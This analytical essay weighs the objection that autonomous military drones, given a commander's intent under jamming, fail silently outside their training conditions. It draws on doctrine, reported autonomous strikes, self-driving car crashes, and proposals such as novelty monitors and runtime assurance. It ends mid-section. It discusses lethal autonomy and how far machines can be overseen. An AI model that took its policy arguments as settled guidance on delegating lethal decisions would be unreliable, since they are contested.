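# Brittleness outside training conditions as an objection to mission command for machines

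## Mission command and why it might be extended to machines

In mission command, a military commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose the means. Subordinates may depart from the plan when it stops making sense. The armed forces of the United States and Australia, among others, teach this approach to their officers. Enemies now jam the radio links through which people steer drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so some planners want to give machines a purpose, some limits, and freedom to change their actions without further orders. This arrangement is machine mission command. A common objection is that machines are brittle. They work in the situations their makers prepared for and fail outside them, often without warning, whereas a human subordinate would notice that something was wrong.

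### What the doctrine asks of a subordinate

Mission command, or *Auftragstaktik* in German, grew out of reforms that Prussian officers began after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, taught that no plan holds with any certainty past the first clash with the enemy's main force. The German army wrote his method into its regulations in 1888.

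Modern mission command starts from the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Under the US Army's basic manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), the intent should let subordinates achieve the desired result without further orders, even when the operation doesn't go to plan. An intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Commanders then issue mission orders, which specify the result but not the method. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023), commanders likewise direct what to do and why, and subordinates work out how.

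A statement of intent can be very short. On 11 September 2001 Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb had seven special-operations helicopters on the US east coast and was ordered to "go help Americans". For a week his crews flew rescue missions into the World Trade Center site and the Pentagon without asking for more guidance. Three words were enough because the crews already knew nearly everything else, such as who would need lifting out and which risks were worth running. The US Air Force advises commanders to omit whatever a subordinate can work out alone. A good statement of intent therefore relies on how much the recipient already knows, which matters if the recipient is a machine.

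The third element, disciplined initiative, is the one in dispute. The Air Force defines it as acting inventively "when existing orders no longer fit the situation", and also when an unforeseen danger or opportunity appears. The Army similarly defines it as following the plan until subordinates realize that it no longer suits their situation. Under both definitions, subordinates must recognize for themselves that their orders no longer fit before they can improvise. A drone may fly, aim and find routes very well and still be unable to recognize this.

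The US Army requires subordinates to use initiative when their orders no longer apply. They must judge whether acting would serve the higher commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. If time permits, they try to report first. If they cannot reach the commander, they must depart from the orders. If they are unsure whether to contact the commander or seize a passing opportunity, they should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent.

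The Army illustrates mission command with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked the nearest German or Italian positions, cut communications lines and blocked roads, and German reports overstated their numbers by up to ten times. The drop plan was useless by then, but the men knew their purpose was to shield an amphibious landing. The Air Force has an example of the opposite approach, from Vietnam. During Operation Linebacker II, a headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the B-52 raids on the North. It sent successive formations to Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and restricted defensive manoeuvres on their bomb runs. Crews knew these orders were contributing to the losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. North Vietnamese defences shot down or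 damaged 24 of the bombers.

Doctrine also sets conditions on this freedom. Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for how it is used. The Army bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Bunker, and separately Hepworth and colleagues, have rated machines against each principle. The US Air Force rules out mission command for work that demands uniformity, such as nuclear operations, and lets commanders keep decisions for themselves when subordinates lack the "ability, knowledge, information, or awareness" to make them.

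The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) replaces mission command as the single model with a spectrum from mission command to prescriptive command, and adds verification to the list of principles. It also states that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform", whatever technology does. That claim is about commanders, however, and the proposal to extend mission command to machines treats them as subordinates. The American condition about awareness is more useful to critics of the proposal because it applies to any subordinate.

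### Why jamming creates the demand

An operator flying a drone by remote control needs a radio link to receive pictures and send commands. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise. Daniels (2026) argues that US forces should presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations, whether from jamming, cyber attack or attacks on satellites. Several defence technology firms supported the report, *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, which Daniels wrote for the Atlantic Council.

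A machine that loses its communications link can stop (for an aircraft, this means landing, circling or flying home), carry on with its last order, or judge for itself what the order now requires.

Stopping is often the safest course for bystanders, but it gives the enemy an easy defence, because anyone with a strong enough transmitter can stop the attack. Carrying on works as long as the last order still fits the situation, which becomes less likely the longer the machine flies without new information. An enemy who learns the pattern can also exploit it, much as the defenders of Hanoi could exploit the bombers' fixed routes. The remaining choice is machine mission command.

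The reasoning is older than radio. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when its author could not predict the circumstances its recipient would face. Such an order should stress the objective and leave the means open. A commander whose link to a drone is jammed has the same problem as a general who relied on messengers, because neither can count on new orders arriving in time.

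This argument for delegation gives good reasons to want a subordinate that can judge for itself when cut off, but no reason to believe that a given machine can do so. Daniels treats the need and the ability separately. He recommends testing military AI against battlefield conditions that it never saw in training, and he treats the trust of the people who must use it as a separate problem from acquiring the technology.

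Limited manpower is a second reason, independent of jamming, to extend mission command to machines. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that each drone now needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly through all but the most basic tasks. An army that wants thousands of drones in the air at once cannot easily find enough pilots.

### What armed forces delegate in late 2026

Until recently, machine vision was used at scale only to lock a drone onto a target that an operator had already picked and steer it over the last stretch. Two cases reported in 2026 go beyond that.

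In January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout software flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and pressed the start button, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's coverage. A pilot stood by throughout, with the data link up, but never intervened. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the aircraft relied on a map that people had drawn. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that the model was small enough to run on that miniature Nvidia computer. The trial showed that a drone can detect, rank and target objects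 on board without using the data link. However, nobody was jamming the aircraft, and one successful strike on a test range is weak evidence of how it would perform in battle.

The other case comes from the war in Ukraine, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and drone experts think it was fully autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. The drones, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. Each carried an Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars. Because the Russians had not encrypted it, the experts could read the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed what it had learned to recognize. They believe that an operator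 sends the drone to a particular site, such as a gas station, and that the software then picks the final target there, such as the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these are the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone of this kind. The account comes from one side of the war, but a missing antenna is hard to explain unless the drone was autonomous. Ukraine is also testing systems that select targets in Russian-annexed Crimea.

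Both cases amount to less than mission command. People set the place and purpose of the strike, and the software chose among the objects it found there. Neither aircraft, as described, could detect that the strike no longer made sense. They had latitude in how to carry it out within a small area, but lacked the initiative that doctrine attaches to that latitude.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for many vehicles at once. In the DIU's announcement (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asked for technology that lets people command through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is close to a description of a mission order.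 General-purpose language models make such a request plausible.

Translating an order is a different task from recognizing that it no longer applies. Some developers are working on the second task too. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a commercial orchestrator, built on a model called Fury, that drafts a plan from a written prompt and submits it for human approval. It then assigns tasks to ground and air vehicles and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. All of this depends on reports from the vehicles. If jamming cuts them off from the orchestrator, each vehicle has to rely on its own onboard decision-making.

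The demand is unlikely to fade. *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance the US Army issued in October, calls for autonomous systems to reach units "at scale". In its foreword, General Christopher LaNeve also insists that war remains a human contest of wills in which judgment matters.

### Rules, learned models and how they fail

Engineers can give a machine its behaviour in two ways, and a single drone may combine them. In rule-based autonomy, people write the rules or models that the machine follows. A rule might tell a drone to climb and fly home if it loses its link for thirty seconds, or to attack any radar whose signal matches a stored list. In learned autonomy, the behaviour comes from a model fitted to data or to simulated experience. To get a model to recognise trucks, engineers don't write a description of a truck but show the model many thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its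 internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

Both learned and rule-based systems have training conditions. For a learned system, these are the range of situations represented in its data or simulations. For a rule-based system, the term is used loosely to mean the situations its designers assumed when they wrote the rules. An input or situation unlike those conditions is out-of-distribution. Whether something is out-of-distribution depends on what went into the machine, so a scene that any conscript would find ordinary can be far out-of-distribution for a drone whose makers collected all their pictures in summer.

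Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions depart from those a system was built or trained for. All equipment performs worse in bad conditions, but a brittle system may work almost perfectly up to some point and fail badly just past it. Good results before that point are therefore a poor guide to performance beyond it.

A system fails silently when it gives no sign, internally or externally, that anything is wrong. A drone that reports "no target recognized" in fog has failed openly, and its designers can plan for that. If it reports a tank with 97 per cent confidence when the object is a hay wagon, neither its own software nor a distant commander has any cue to intervene. Silent failures are the more serious kind for a machine out of contact, because no person is watching who might catch the error.

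### Eight drones and a bridge

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends eight attack drones, all running the same software, to stop enemy vehicles crossing a bridge. The purpose is to give friendly troops on the near bank time to dig in. The drones may strike only vehicles on the bridge and its approaches. The enemy jams the drones' link while they are on their way. When they arrive, one of three things has changed since the commander gave the order.

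In one version, the enemy has fitted its vehicles with a kind of cover that does not appear in the drones' training data. The order is still sound, and a good subordinate would recognize the covered trucks and carry it out. The drones, however, might find no targets or find the wrong ones.

In another case, the vehicles and the order are what the commander expected, but smoke and falling snow have degraded the images. The right action depends on how degraded they are, and on whether the drones can come lower, wait, or look from another angle.

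In the last version, friendly troops have taken the bridge, and the vehicles crossing it are their own. If the light is perfect and the two armies use similar trucks, every image may lie well inside the training conditions, and the recognition software may be working exactly as its makers intended. But the order was based on the assumption that anyone driving across the bridge is an enemy, which is no longer true, so a machine could attack its own side without misidentifying any of the trucks. The Air Force's phrase about orders that no longer fit is meant for this situation.

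## The objection that machines do not notice when a plan stops making sense

A human pilot ordered to attack the bridge might wonder why the troops on the near bank weren't firing at the trucks coming towards them. That doubt could make the pilot hold fire and look again. Critics of machine mission command argue that a drone with the same order would attack, because nothing in its software would raise the doubt.

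Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later studied robotic warfare at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a general version of this objection in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He writes that autonomous systems, unlike people, "lack the ability to step outside their instructions" and use common sense. They do exactly what their programming specifies, so they are reliable only while the programming suits the situation. One of his everyday examples is an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon may work well under normal conditions, perhaps better than a person, but he is concerned about how it will behave under other conditions.

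### The argument step by step

The objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Commanders grant disciplined initiative so that subordinates can handle situations nobody foresaw.
2. Machines are unreliable in situations their makers did not foresee.
3. Machines that fail in such situations often give no sign of it.
4. Human subordinates usually notice when a situation no longer fits their orders.
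5. Commanders should therefore not delegate this initiative to machines.

American doctrine supports the claim about why commanders grant initiative, because it defines initiative in terms of orders that no longer fit the situation. Commanders also have more ordinary reasons to give a drone some latitude, such as sparing an operator the work of steering it, and the objection does not apply to those uses.

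Accident records and experiments provide evidence on whether machines are unreliable in unforeseen situations. For rule-based systems, the useful cases are those in which events fell outside what the people who wrote the rules had assumed. For learned systems, the evidence is how far accuracy drops on data unlike the training data, and how confident the models remain as it drops.

Whether these failures are silent depends on how well the drone's novelty monitor works. This component estimates whether the present situation is outside the conditions the drone was trained on. Even a perfect monitor would only raise an alarm. The drone would then need a safe action to take, and there may not be one in the middle of a battle.

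Proponents of the objection give the least scrutiny to its premise that people notice when a plan stops making sense, although Scharre supplies cases on both sides. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The human operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. Petrov's success doesn't establish that people usually notice, and the premise needs evidence of how often they do.

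Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on the alternatives. Under jamming, the commander chooses between a drone that may misjudge, a drone that goes home, and a crew at risk. A commander might reasonably accept a small chance of misjudgment, so it matters whether testing can show that the chance is small in conditions that rarely occur.

### Three things a subordinate can notice

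"Noticing that something is wrong" covers at least three abilities, and the bridge example separates them.

Recognition is noticing what is in front of you. When the enemy puts an unfamiliar cover on its trucks, a subordinate with good recognition can still identify them as trucks.

Competence here means noticing whether you are in a position to judge. In smoke and falling snow, a competent subordinate realizes the view is too poor to tell a truck from an ambulance, and flies lower or waits.

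Understanding the purpose of an order means noticing whether the task still serves what the commander wanted. If the order is to strike vehicles crossing a bridge to protect friendly troops, and those troops then take the bridge, the strike would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

A machine could have any of these abilities without the others. A drone that measured the quality of its own images could hold its fire in the snow without any information about why anyone wanted the bridge closed. A novelty monitor that compares images with the training data might help with the smoke and perhaps with the strange covers, but it would not flag a clear picture of an ordinary truck.

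Purpose is the hardest of the three to build in, because the clues lie mostly outside the picture. To find the quiet on the near bank suspicious, a subordinate has to know that armed friendly troops are there and would normally fire on enemy vehicles. A human pilot cut off by the same jamming wouldn't have heard that the bridge had changed hands either, but has much more background knowledge and can use it to recognize a small oddity as a warning.

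Disciplined initiative depends most on understanding the purpose of an order, but much of the evidence against machines concerns how well they recognize objects. Evidence that drones misidentify trucks is a good reason to distrust them, but it does not show how they would handle an obsolete order.

### Evidence from self-driving cars

Armed forces rarely publish their failures, so Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, looks at self-driving cars, whose accidents must be reported. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she sorts the cars' 2023 crashes in California into four kinds.

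| Kind of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the vehicle behind hits it | 50% |
| Mishandling of another road user's unexpected action | 33% |
| Missed detection of a real obstacle | 10% |
| Bad plan despite correct detection | 7% |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the missed detections and the bad plans. The two kinds that make up 83 per cent of the crashes emerged after the cars were on real roads. This is good evidence that makers cannot list in advance the ways their machines will fail, even after years of work and billions of dollars of spending.

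Her main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard, but struck her, and she fell underneath. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The car had no sensors pointing under its body. Its camera had detected her and its accelerometers had registered an impact just afterwards, but the software did not infer from the two that she must be under the car. A human driver who had watched someone disappear below the bonnet would probably have realised this.

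This case involves more than a recognition failure. Pulling over after a collision usually makes everyone safer, but here it did the opposite. The car followed a normally sensible routine when the reason for it no longer applied. Critics fear something similar from a drone over the captured bridge.

The percentages describe the mix of crashes, not how many there were, so they cannot show that self-driving cars crash more often than people do. Cummings also rejects claims that the cars drive better than people, arguing that no company runs them without people. Remote operators interpret confusing scenes for the cars or take over the driving. If she is right, the cars' record overstates how well autonomous weapons would perform, since a jammed drone cannot get help from a remote operator.

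She extends the argument to generative AI, which she says cannot reliably reason about space, do mathematics or check whether it has carried out a task correctly. The studies she cites date from 2020 to 2024, and some tested GPT-4 or older models. At least the point about mathematics is out of date. However, mathematical problems are well defined, unlike most problems on a battlefield.

### Why critics expect the failures to continue

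A list of accidents does not rule out that engineers will fix each fault as it appears, but the critics also have theories of why such fixes would not be enough.

Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, extends a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen to arrange human reasoning in four levels, which she illustrates with examples from flying. The lowest level is skill, such as keeping an aircraft steady. The second is following rules, such as turning to the checklist when a fire light comes on. The third, knowledge-based reasoning, starts when no rule quite matches the situation and the pilot has to quickly imagine what would happen next. Captain Chesley Sullenberger did this in 2009, when birds disabled both engines of his airliner over New York and he chose to land on the Hudson River. The highest level is expertise, which adds fast, intuitive judgment under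 the greatest uncertainty.

In this scheme uncertainty rises with each level, and computers do best at the bottom. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, could already land itself after losing its link because it had a rule for that event. Deciding whether the mission justifies flying on without a link takes knowledge. Mission command requires initiative when the rules no longer fit the situation, which on Cummings's account is what machines handle worst. She called their algorithms "inherently brittle" and warned that they might miss an event only slightly different from those in their data.

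Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, starts from the American military theorist John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop in which people observe, orient, decide and act. Orientation means making sense of what one observes in the light of experience, culture and changing circumstances. Armed forces like the loop because the side that completes it faster gains an advantage, and AI could make it faster. Johnson argues that AI can speed up observation but cannot supply orientation. An enemy changes the rules during the war, so past data may mislead. People cope by looking for the best explanation of what they see and by metacognition, or reflection on their own thinking, which is roughly competence in the sense above. Johnson accepts that human mental short cuts also produce biases and blind spots.

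Most of Johnson's article is about software that advises human commanders. He also fears that detailed live information will tempt generals to run small units from afar, which would weaken mission command among people. His case against a drone acting alone is therefore indirect, though his reasons for doubting the software's judgment would also apply to the drone.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), two scholars of international relations, make the boldest version of this objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that command needs abduction, while machine learning relies on induction. Induction generalizes from many cases. For example, after training on thousands of labelled pictures, a model assigns the label "truck" to the next similar shape. Abduction starts with a few puzzling facts and infers the hypothesis that would best explain them. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*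 credits the American scientist Charles Sanders Peirce with introducing the concept in the 19th century. Hunter and Bowen hold that one kind of reasoning cannot replace the other, so neither more data nor more computing power will make machine learning capable of abduction.

In the bridge example, if every vehicle on the bridge in past reports was hostile, induction suggests that the next one is too. Abduction starts from the odd fact that nobody on the near bank is shooting and looks for the best explanation. The friendly troops there may be dead, hiding or short of ammunition, or the trucks may be theirs. If the trucks are also moving slowly with their headlights on, the last explanation becomes the best one, even if no earlier mission looked like this. Petrov reasoned the same way when he decided that a faulty computer was more likely than a war that began with only five missiles.

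The weak step in Hunter and Bowen's argument is inferring what a system can do from how engineers build it. Fitting a model to data is an inductive process, but that doesn't mean the finished model can only extend old patterns of the simplest kind. A model fitted to millions of written explanations might propose good explanations for facts those explanations didn't cover. Experiments, rather than a definition of machine learning, are needed to determine whether current general-purpose models do this reliably.

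### Today's machines or any possible machine

The critics differ on how long they expect the objection to last. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) calls machine intelligence "brittle" and human intelligence robust, but he adds the condition "barring major advances" in computing methods that imitate the brain, such as neural networks. Neural networks have since become the standard way to build machine vision, although this doesn't prove that they have removed the brittleness.

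In a note to his 2016 report, Scharre accepts that a future artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could in theory consider the wider context and adapt. But he thinks it would bring other and possibly worse dangers. He also sees a drawback in smaller advances, because a more sophisticated system can handle more situations but its operators find it harder to predict where it will fail.

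Cummings wrote in 2017 that expert judgment was beyond computers "for now". Nine years later she is still unimpressed, but she recommends physical test ranges and strict certification rather than a ban on AI in weapons. This suggests she thinks a machine could eventually pass. Johnson limits his argument to narrow AI, which handles specific tasks, and says that a general AI could in principle complete Boyd's whole loop without people.

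Hunter and Bowen go furthest, arguing that more data or computing power would not fix the problem. They too are writing about narrow AI. They dismiss general AI as science fiction and, following Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*, say that no known research programme could lead to it. They therefore claim that machine learning cannot do the job and that no alternative is known. This does not prove that no machine could ever do it.

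The objection is mostly about particular kinds of machine, so it has to be checked again as the machines change. An armed force deciding what to buy this year can reject a machine because of its present weaknesses, but a permanent rule against machine mission command would need some other support, such as a moral argument that only people should make these decisions.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

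Scharre also objects that a fleet can suffer a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once from one shared cause. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, tsunami waves more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Having many generators helped little because they stood on low ground and were exposed to the same flood.

Copies of a program have even more in common. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all of their onboard computer systems shut down and the aircraft were nearly lost. Everyone knew where the date line was, but no test had shown what the software would do there.

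Suppose that each of the eight drones at the bridge has a probability of 0.1 of misreading the scene. If their errors are independent, the probability that all eight misread it is 0.1 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.1⁸ = 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million.

If the eight drones run identical software and receive the same view, they are either all correct or all wrong, and the probability that all eight are wrong rises to 0.1. It cannot go higher, because the eight cannot all be wrong more often than any one of them is.

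Real drones approach from different angles, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. Even a small overlap in their failures greatly reduces the protection that using several drones seems to give. If just 2 per cent of scenes cause every copy to fail, the chance that all eight fail is at least 0.02, two million times the figure for independent errors.

Shared errors don't raise the average number of mistakes, which is 0.8 drones per mission either way, but they do make the mistakes cluster. With independent errors, at least one drone goes wrong in about 57 per cent of missions (1 − 0.9⁸), but the rest nearly always carry on correctly. With identical drones, all eight go wrong together in 10 per cent of missions, and none do in the remaining 90 per cent.

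Which pattern is worse depends on the mistake. If the drones fail to recognize covered trucks, the independent fleet will almost always have some drones that can attack, while the identical fleet will leave the troops on the near bank without help one time in ten. If the drones attack friendly vehicles, the identical fleet can destroy a whole column at once. But in a crisis where a single wrong strike could start a war, the independent fleet is more dangerous because it is far more likely to make at least one error.

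Jamming makes it harder to contain failures that come in clusters. Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that someone has chosen, while the Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. An operator who saw the first drone hit a friendly truck could call off the other seven only if the link still worked. An enemy who discovers a cover that fools one drone can also put it on every truck.

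Scharre thinks people have a natural defence here, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He is right about soldiers who judge for themselves, but people do fail together when they all follow one plan, as the B-52 crews did on their fixed routes to Hanoi. Mission command partly guards against this by spreading judgment among many different people. A commander who delegates to eight copies of one program gets much less of that protection than one who delegates to eight crews.

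## The replies in defence of delegating to machines

Defenders of machine mission command mostly accept that today's drones cannot reason as Petrov did. They argue that this matters less than critics think, because a machine can stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, because people do the same job badly, because newer models know more about the world, or because a commander can hand over some decisions and keep others. Each argument answers a different step of the objection, and someone can accept one without accepting the rest.

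### Knowing when to stop

Engineers often make devices safe without making them clever. A kettle's fuse melts when too much current flows, cutting the power without identifying what went wrong.

The engineering reply applies this idea to drones. When a novelty monitor raises an alarm, the drone switches to a simpler fallback behaviour that people arranged in advance, such as holding fire and climbing away. A related method, runtime assurance, uses a second program to check the complex controller while it runs and override it before it breaks a stated safety condition. Both methods require the drone to detect trouble, but not to understand it. An engineer can therefore accept everything Hunter and Bowen say about abduction and still deny that machines must fail silently.

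Suppose, for illustration, that one scene in twenty is unlike anything in the drone's training data, and that the drone would misjudge half of those. Without a monitor, mistakes about unfamiliar scenes would occur in 2.5 per cent of all scenes. A monitor that detects nine in ten unfamiliar scenes and makes the drone hold fire would cut that to 0.25 per cent. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in one familiar scene in twenty, the drone holds fire needlessly in 4.75 per cent of all scenes, and just over half of the alarms are false. A commander might accept that if holding fire does little harm.

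American policy relies partly on this reasoning. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, summarizes a 2012 Defense Department directive as requiring fail-safes against possible failures. On Corn's reading, the design must let people intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the system need not operate without error. Mines that destroy themselves after a set time are a crude relative of the fail-safe. The Bush administration cited such mines when it declined to sign the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They are no better than older mines at distinguishing a soldier from a child, but they stay dangerous for less time.

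According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs human help, for instance to avoid a collision. Devitt suggests that the logs of such craft could also alert people to lost sensors or "perception of surprising environments", which is roughly what a novelty monitor does.

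But the Bluebottle's fallback is a person at the other end of a radio link, and the directive's fail-safe also assumes that somebody can intervene. A jammed drone has to carry its fallback on board. In the captured bridge case, designers would also need a check on the assumptions behind the order, such as whether the friendly troops on the near bank are still firing. Somebody would still have to think of that assumption beforehand, and the monitor was supposed to remove that difficulty.

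### The soldier who would otherwise do the job

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons soundly, keeps fear and anger in check, and does what reason recommends. Heller is disputing the premise that human subordinates usually notice when something is wrong.

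Heller's standard is whether a machine can comply with the law of war at least as well as the soldier it replaces. He points out that most critics who argue from consequences accept this standard, including Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings. Heller also thinks the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions would oblige a state to use a machine if it would spare more civilians than soldiers would.

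The argument is easiest to follow in a case that Human Rights Watch invented to support a ban on such weapons. Two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier, and their frightened mother chases them, shouting at them to stop. Human Rights Watch expects the soldier to recognize that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, whereas an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

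Heller considers several versions of the case. If the guns look like toys, the task is object recognition, which machines do well. If the mother shouts "put your toys down", the task is recognizing words, and the machine may know the language when the soldier doesn't. Heller concedes that a person is better equipped to read the scene only if the guns look real and the mother's words don't clarify the situation. But he then imagines that person as a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, is terrified, and recently saw a close friend killed. There is fighting all around, and the boys are fifteen. Heller thinks this recruit is very likely to misread the scene despite having the human ability to understand it.

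In one psychological study he cites, researchers showed operators of the Patriot air defence system a series of aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of friend or foe. The earlier a misleading sign appeared, the more likely the operators were to rely on it, and accurate information that arrived later did not change their decisions. The study bears directly on mission command because disciplined initiative is supposed to prevent people from sticking to a first reading after new information contradicts it.

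Heller also expects a machine to wait longer than a soldier before shooting, because it has no instinct for self-preservation. That point has long been associated with the American roboticist Ronald Arkin.

Larry Lewis reached a related view by studying actual operations. In a report for CNA (2018), an American research organisation that has long analysed military operations, he questions the common belief that human control of the trigger pull is a cure for the risks of autonomy. Later that year, in *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) argued that common fears about these weapons ignore the larger process through which armed forces decide on and deliver force. He rated the danger to civilians and friendly troops from the feared problems as low, and thought that poor testing and other neglected matters deserved more attention. He compared the focus on these fears to a safety drive at BP,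 in which the chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. A later CNA report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, recommends that states consider how AI could protect civilians as well as how to stop it harming them.

The comparative reply is right that a drone should be judged against what the commander would otherwise have to use, not against a perfect pilot. But Heller's evidence about machines is much weaker than his evidence about people. He cites a Chinese system that sorts photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, and a security product that recognizes some types of gun with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Those figures are little evidence of how such systems perform in conditions their developers did not prepare for, which are the conditions the brittleness objection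 concerns.

Heller shows that the law often depends on outward signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, so a weapon can often comply without reading anyone's mind. This argument is also of limited use here, because an obsolete order comes with no such sign. Heller accepts that machines lack common sense, and in 2023 he thought that supplying it would probably take an artificial general intelligence, which he considered decades away. A drone that has lost its communications link is also cut off from much of the larger process Lewis describes.

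Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that handing decisions to machines can reduce human error while introducing new types of mistake. For example, eight drones that share a fault could all attack the same column by mistake, even if they err less often on average than soldiers do.

### Machines that know more about the world

The critics' theories mostly concern machines built for one narrow job, but developers train general-purpose models on text and pictures about nearly everything, including ambushes, retreats and captured bridges. A drone carrying such a model could receive, in words, the commander's purpose and what the commander believed when giving the order, and compare both with its sensor data. If the order mentioned friendly troops on the near bank, the model might flag their silence as a reason to doubt that the trucks were hostile,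 without anyone having written a rule about silent infantry.

If this worked consistently, machines would become reliable in situations their makers did not foresee, and the objection's second premise would no longer be true. Scharre did not rule out such a change.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this reply in *Meaningful Human Command*. They judge machines better suited to mission command than Bunker did six years earlier, which they attribute partly to recent advances in AI. They think a machine can act on a "functional model" of the objectives, the limits and the commander's intent without understanding the mission as a person does.

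Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that although researchers have questionnaires for measuring how well people understand a robot, in work on shared understanding the machine's side is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They also write that AI must improve before a robot can interpret a commander's intent and plan a mission around it. Experiments are needed to show whether general-purpose models already do this well enough, and they report none of their own.

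### Handing over some decisions and keeping others

Someone can accept all four premises of the objection and still reject its conclusion, because a commander has options between controlling a drone remotely and letting it act without restriction. The conditional position is that machines may make particular kinds of choices within limits that people set and test.

The replies start from Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). Bunker, a security scholar then teaching at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, holds that mission command was meant only for people commanding people, but he assessed which of the US Army's seven principles of mission command a machine could satisfy.

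A Croatian review by Viher (2020) argues that machines meet the mission command principles of competence and risk acceptance, because both can come from calculation and neither depends on emotion. In his view, machines fail on mutual trust, which people build over time through shared experience. They only partly meet the principle of shared understanding, since a machine can follow the logic of a situation but not its moral side. They also only partly meet the principles of commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, because they can manage problems with a clear mathematical definition, such as chess, go or poker, but their decisions become markedly worse than human ones as complexity grows.

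For initiative, this rating is less of a compromise than it sounds, because Bunker allows machines initiative when a problem is well defined, while doctrine prescribes it mainly when the problem is no longer the one in the orders. According to AUSA, the US Army association that published the paper, he still called for "a full-on review" of how AI would work under mission command. Viher adds that Bunker wanted exercises, simulations and war games to test it.

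### A casualty, a fallen tree and a lost link

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", a popular standard for autonomous weapons that has a person oversee the machine and able to step in. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the intent and the limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. They argue that constant control defeats the purpose of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

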